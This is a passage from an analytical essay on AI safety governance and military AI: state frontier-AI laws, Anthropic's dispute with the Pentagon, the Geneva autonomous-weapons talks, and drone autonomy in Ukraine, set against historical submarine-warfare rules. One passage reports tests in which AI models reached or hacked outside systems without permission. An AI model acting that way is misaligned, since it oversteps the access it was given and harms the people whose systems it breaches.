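The record it creates is still useful. A developer that failed to comply in California and then misreported its compliance, as German submarine commanders misreported sinkings in their logs, would commit a second violation. A developer that weakened its framework would have to publish a dated explanation that rivals, legislators and courts could read.

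New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should catch breaches that a company would not report itself. But they will do less to prevent erosion if auditors judge each company only by its own framework, because the company could lower its standards before an audit.

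These fines are tiny compared with the money at stake. A $1 million penalty is about a thousandth of one percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fine removed the temptation to break a rule only when it was as large as the gain from breaking it. But a company found in breach could lose more than the fine because of lawsuits and bad publicity.

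Amodei's proposed federal law would come closer to a common rule. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and wants companies that comply with the law to still face lawsuits for harm they cause.

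The hardest part to define is when the government should block a model. Amodei would have it do so when capabilities pass a threshold without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing risk is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could at least measure computing power, whereas the meaning of "corresponding" could cause as much argument as that of "merchant vessel" did under the 1936 protocol.

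### Capture, China and antitrust

The first objection is that large companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller ones. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises this suspicion about the latest appeals. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money that a small company may not have. Berkowitz reports that in September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a model, which meets part of that challenge.

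The state laws partly answer this objection because their revenue thresholds exempt small developers. A company seeking protection would also have reason to ask for a federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability, and Amodei opposes both. But the details of testing and licensing are still undecided, and the largest companies will have the most influence over them. Self-interest and real concern can lead to the same proposal, so the rules should be judged by what they would do.

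Foreign competition limits how far American companies could slow down, even if they all agreed to. In September Amodei acknowledged that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of that. In Lifland's model, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That delay would fit within the lead but use up much of it.

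In reply, Amodei proposes preserving the lead through export controls and using some of it for safety. Lifland doubts this would provide enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause American AI research now to show that the United States was serious about reaching one.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a pact among AI companies to hold back new models could look like a scheme to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause, joint testing and sharing incident reports among useful forms of cooperation. He argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024, and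 Amodei has since sought an antitrust waiver.

This makes Sacks's challenge harder to meet than it sounds. Each company can lawfully slow down by itself, but it has no assurance that the others will follow, and a joint promise could expose them all to legal action. Felstead proposes new legal protections for safety cooperation, modeled on existing ones for joint research. A waiver would revive the first objection by letting the largest companies decide together when new products appear. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the pace itself, since companies obeying a law do not need an agreement with one another.

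### Who would notice a breach

Restraint can depend on reciprocity only if competitors know whether others are keeping their promises. The current arrangements differ in who would find a breach and what would happen next.

| Restraint | Who could find a breach | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company's auditor or board committee | Pressure to fix the problem, with no legal penalty |
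| Anthropic's release pause | Anyone, if it released a new model | Public criticism |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay and 14-day wait | Employees and embedded evaluators | Public criticism, if someone spoke out |
| A framework under SB 53 | Employees, or officials reading incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Government or licensed testers and embedded evaluators | An order blocking training or release |

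Companies sometimes report their own failures, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did when they disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems without permission. But Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord requires can find a danger without anyone acting on it.

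The accord's outside auditors report to the board of the company they examine. If the board doesn't share their findings, rivals will know that the company has hired an auditor but not whether the company's controls work.

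## Restraints on military AI among states and suppliers

The joint pledges and state laws cover how companies build and test AI models, but not how armed forces use them. Some suppliers have tried to limit military use through published principles and contract terms. For more than a decade, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

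### What Google and OpenAI gave up

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a company blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Their claim of necessity was thin because they did not accuse a rival of breaking a similar promise or estimate the harm the pledge had done.

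OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed that phrase but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said the old wording had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do work such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change was a reasonable correction to a very broad rule, but it also left room for work closer to combat. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

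### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, describes them as contract terms barring the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a clause. The company refused on 26 February.

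On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The dispute was partly about who would set the limits. Some limits on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon policy, which the defense secretary can rewrite. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could therefore have loosened some of the limits on its own use of Claude, while a prohibition in the contract would have stayed in place even if the policy changed.

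The government mainly argued that its action was necessary because Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's majority accepted this, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The danger is real in principle, since a company that can change or withdraw a model could disrupt an operation that depends on it. But a contract could guarantee uninterrupted service and still prohibit two uses. The argument is therefore a better reason to bar suppliers from interfering than to demand that Anthropic drop its prohibitions. The 180-day limit also fits poorly with an urgent danger, although replacing software in military systems takes time.

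Courts have reached conflicting results on two parallel designations of Anthropic, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which excludes Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the appeals judges found "ample support" for the designation, with one dissent. Because the designations are separate, neither ruling cancels the other.

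Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court appears not to have decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

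The pressure in this dispute came from a customer that was also the government, not from a rival's violation. The US government, which in 1916 had threatened Germany until it restored a restraint, penalized Anthropic for keeping one. Anthropic held to its two prohibitions even though it lost a major customer. This is better evidence of commitment than its biological weapons safeguards, which did not require it to give up business on this scale. Yet 24 February was also the day it released the safety policy that dropped its general promise to pause. Nothing shows that the two decisions were connected, but they suggest that the company was more willing to lose a customer than to risk falling behind its rivals.

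Other suppliers now have more reason to comply. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces rely on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, unless a waiver of up to a year applies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that observers largely consider this a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Trump also told agencies to speed up adoption of models from multiple vendors, so a company that refuses to allow a particular use can expect the Pentagon to buy from a competitor.

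### American policy on human judgment

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has also lacked a clear definition.

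In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing countries agreed, among other things, that armed forces should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no procedure for checking compliance.

In his June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. He complained that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he did not say that this freed the United States to do the same. He ordered agencies to use systems that are reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them when necessary.

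*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, contains a more direct argument from rivalry. It relays Western press accounts of a revised US targeting doctrine under which humans still initiate action. The doctrine reportedly adds that the speed of future wars and the success of adversaries' AI might require fully autonomous systems. If the account is accurate, American planners were preparing for what rivals might do, much as AI companies did when they rewrote their safety policies. But the report is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains, because it is an adversary's news agency retelling other outlets' reports.

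Some senators wanted firmer limits, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would spell out what human judgment requires, including supervision by operators, a way to stop an attack, manual control if the system fails, and records of how the system chose its targets. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The draft would assign testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

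The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on guidance for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Pentagon plans to have the command operating by October 2027.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. By the summer of 2026 a group of experts had a fairly detailed draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker could not anticipate and limit, along with requirements for testing, predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons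 Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists two of the measures for human control: only a human could change a weapon's target or the parameters of its mission, and the user had to be able to deactivate it.

American and Russian diplomats cut many of the proposed safeguards on AI weapons on the last day of the UN experts' talks in September, according to a Washington Post investigation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the cuts included a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua adds in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) that the two countries removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to ethics. They made the changes in a closed meeting, with about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

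The Pentagon's own 2023 directive has provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. Washington may have objected to an international duty rather than to the practice itself, or it may have wanted freedom to change the practice later. The revised directive would help settle this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September, according to Tan.

In November the convention's members met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the proposal changed over the week. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the wording of each version is easy to compare.

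| Stage | What governments would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with the choice left open |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Overnight | Negotiate an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements |
| About 2 a.m. Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
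| By 3:30 a.m. Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

At UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, more than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian. Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed to work on a text for two more years and left its legal force undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

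The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, bdnews24 (2026) reports. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war place duties on states and people, not machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible when software chooses the target.

Governments had not yet agreed on a specific limit that anyone could break, so the Geneva outcome is not an example of erosion. It more closely resembles the 1922 submarine treaty, which never took effect. Countries that want a treaty could write one among themselves, but it would not bind the military powers that blocked one in Geneva.

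### Human control as a rule on use

Supporters of limits often ask for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Like the cruiser rules, this would be a behavioral restraint, and control is a matter of degree. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier version of the Geneva draft, lists ways to maintain control, including limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. One army might let a drone hunt tanks for ten minutes over a single field, while another might let it hunt any vehicle for a day across a province, and both could say that a human had set the limits.

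Governments are already recording their own interpretations of human control. In an automatically generated United Nations transcript of the September talks, Turkey's delegate says that human control should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate adds that a weapon may act on its own within a mission a person has authorized, for example to navigate or protect itself.

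The negotiators defined the weapons their draft covers, an improvement on 1922, when their predecessors refused to define a merchant ship. The chair explained that the draft covers any weapon capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers intended, so a government could not exempt a drone by saying that autonomy was not its main function.

Negotiators have not solved the problem of targets that switch between civilian and military use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that treats the bus as a target may strike after the soldiers have left. Merchant ships posed a similar problem in both world wars. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An earlier draft contained this restriction, but negotiators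 had removed it by August.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an army was complying. A drone under remote control can look exactly like one that has chosen its own target, and the difference may be a software setting. The records in the Senate's draft would help American investigators, but an enemy would not normally see them.

The rule puts an army at the greatest disadvantage when the enemy jams communications. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera and sending commands by radio. A jammer drowns out those signals, so the picture freezes or the drone stops responding. The army can either accept losing the drone or let its onboard software finish the attack. Submarine commanders faced a similar choice under the cruiser rules.

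### Evidence from Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam drones heavily, so the war is a good test of whether jamming reduces human control. Some drones have software that can keep following a target after the radio link fails. The operator still chooses the target, but the drone completes the last part of the flight on its own, and the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears or the target turns out to be friendly.

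Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. On those figures, an army that gave up such guidance would need roughly four to eight times as many drones for each hit. By contrast, Holtzendorff expected unrestricted submarine warfare to increase sinkings by only half. The comparison is rough, and Bondar's figures are not from a controlled test, but it suggests that a rule requiring a live radio link until impact would be under greater pressure than the cruiser rules were.

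Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that avoid jamming without relying on autonomy. These drones trail a thin fiber-optic cable that carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed by radio, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Like the reduced form of the cruiser rules in the German prize code of 1916, this method is workable but has drawbacks.

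Drones that find their own targets are a bigger step, and the evidence for them is weaker. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select its own targets. This is a claim about an enemy's weapon, and it does not show how often operators use that capability. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones capable of independent strikes had appeared in some conflicts but that armies had not deployed them widely, ABC News reported. Jamming has reduced human control over the end of some attacks, but there is little sign that armies have generally stopped choosing the targets.

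It is harder to say whether either side gave up control because the other did. Both adopted similar methods, but heavy jamming would have given each a reason to do so anyway. The main public explanations have been practical. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital technology, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". He did not describe them as a reprisal, and Russia had broken no agreed limit on autonomy that Ukraine could cite. The Ukrainian case therefore fits a claim of necessity better than it fits a tit-for-tat erosion of restraints.

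Better evidence would include the orders on when crews may use autonomous modes, the number of strikes completed without a link, and the rate at which software hits the wrong target. Neither army publishes these regularly. Manufacturers publish success stories, but they have a financial interest in making their drones look effective.

### Restraint out of self-interest

Armed forces have their own reasons to keep people in control. A weapon that misidentifies targets can kill the troops who launched it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Having human crews operate the batteries was not enough, because the crews also needed the time and information to question the system's target identifications.

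In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment by drawing on his service in a US Army Ranger platoon, starting with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. As his title indicates, soldiers also shoot the wrong people, so the case for human control depends on whether a person would catch more errors than the software. That may change as the software improves.

The risk of escalation is another reason for restraint. If an autonomous drone sank a neutral ship, its owner might truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, but the neutral country might not believe the claim. Britain reacted this way to the sinking of the Athenia. A government that wants to avoid a wider war therefore benefits from being able to recall its weapons and explain what they did.

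These incentives protect some people better than others. An army suffers directly when its drones hit its own soldiers, but it may lose little when they kill an enemy who was trying to surrender, so self-interest may not lead it to prevent such killings. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a serious risk of such killings, and it wants those weapons banned.

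The incentives also weaken under pressure. An army that is losing most of its drones to jamming may accept more errors in exchange for more hits, especially if it believes the enemy has already done so. Long after it stopped requiring an operator who could call off the attack, it would probably still limit where a drone can search for targets, because those limits protect its own troops.
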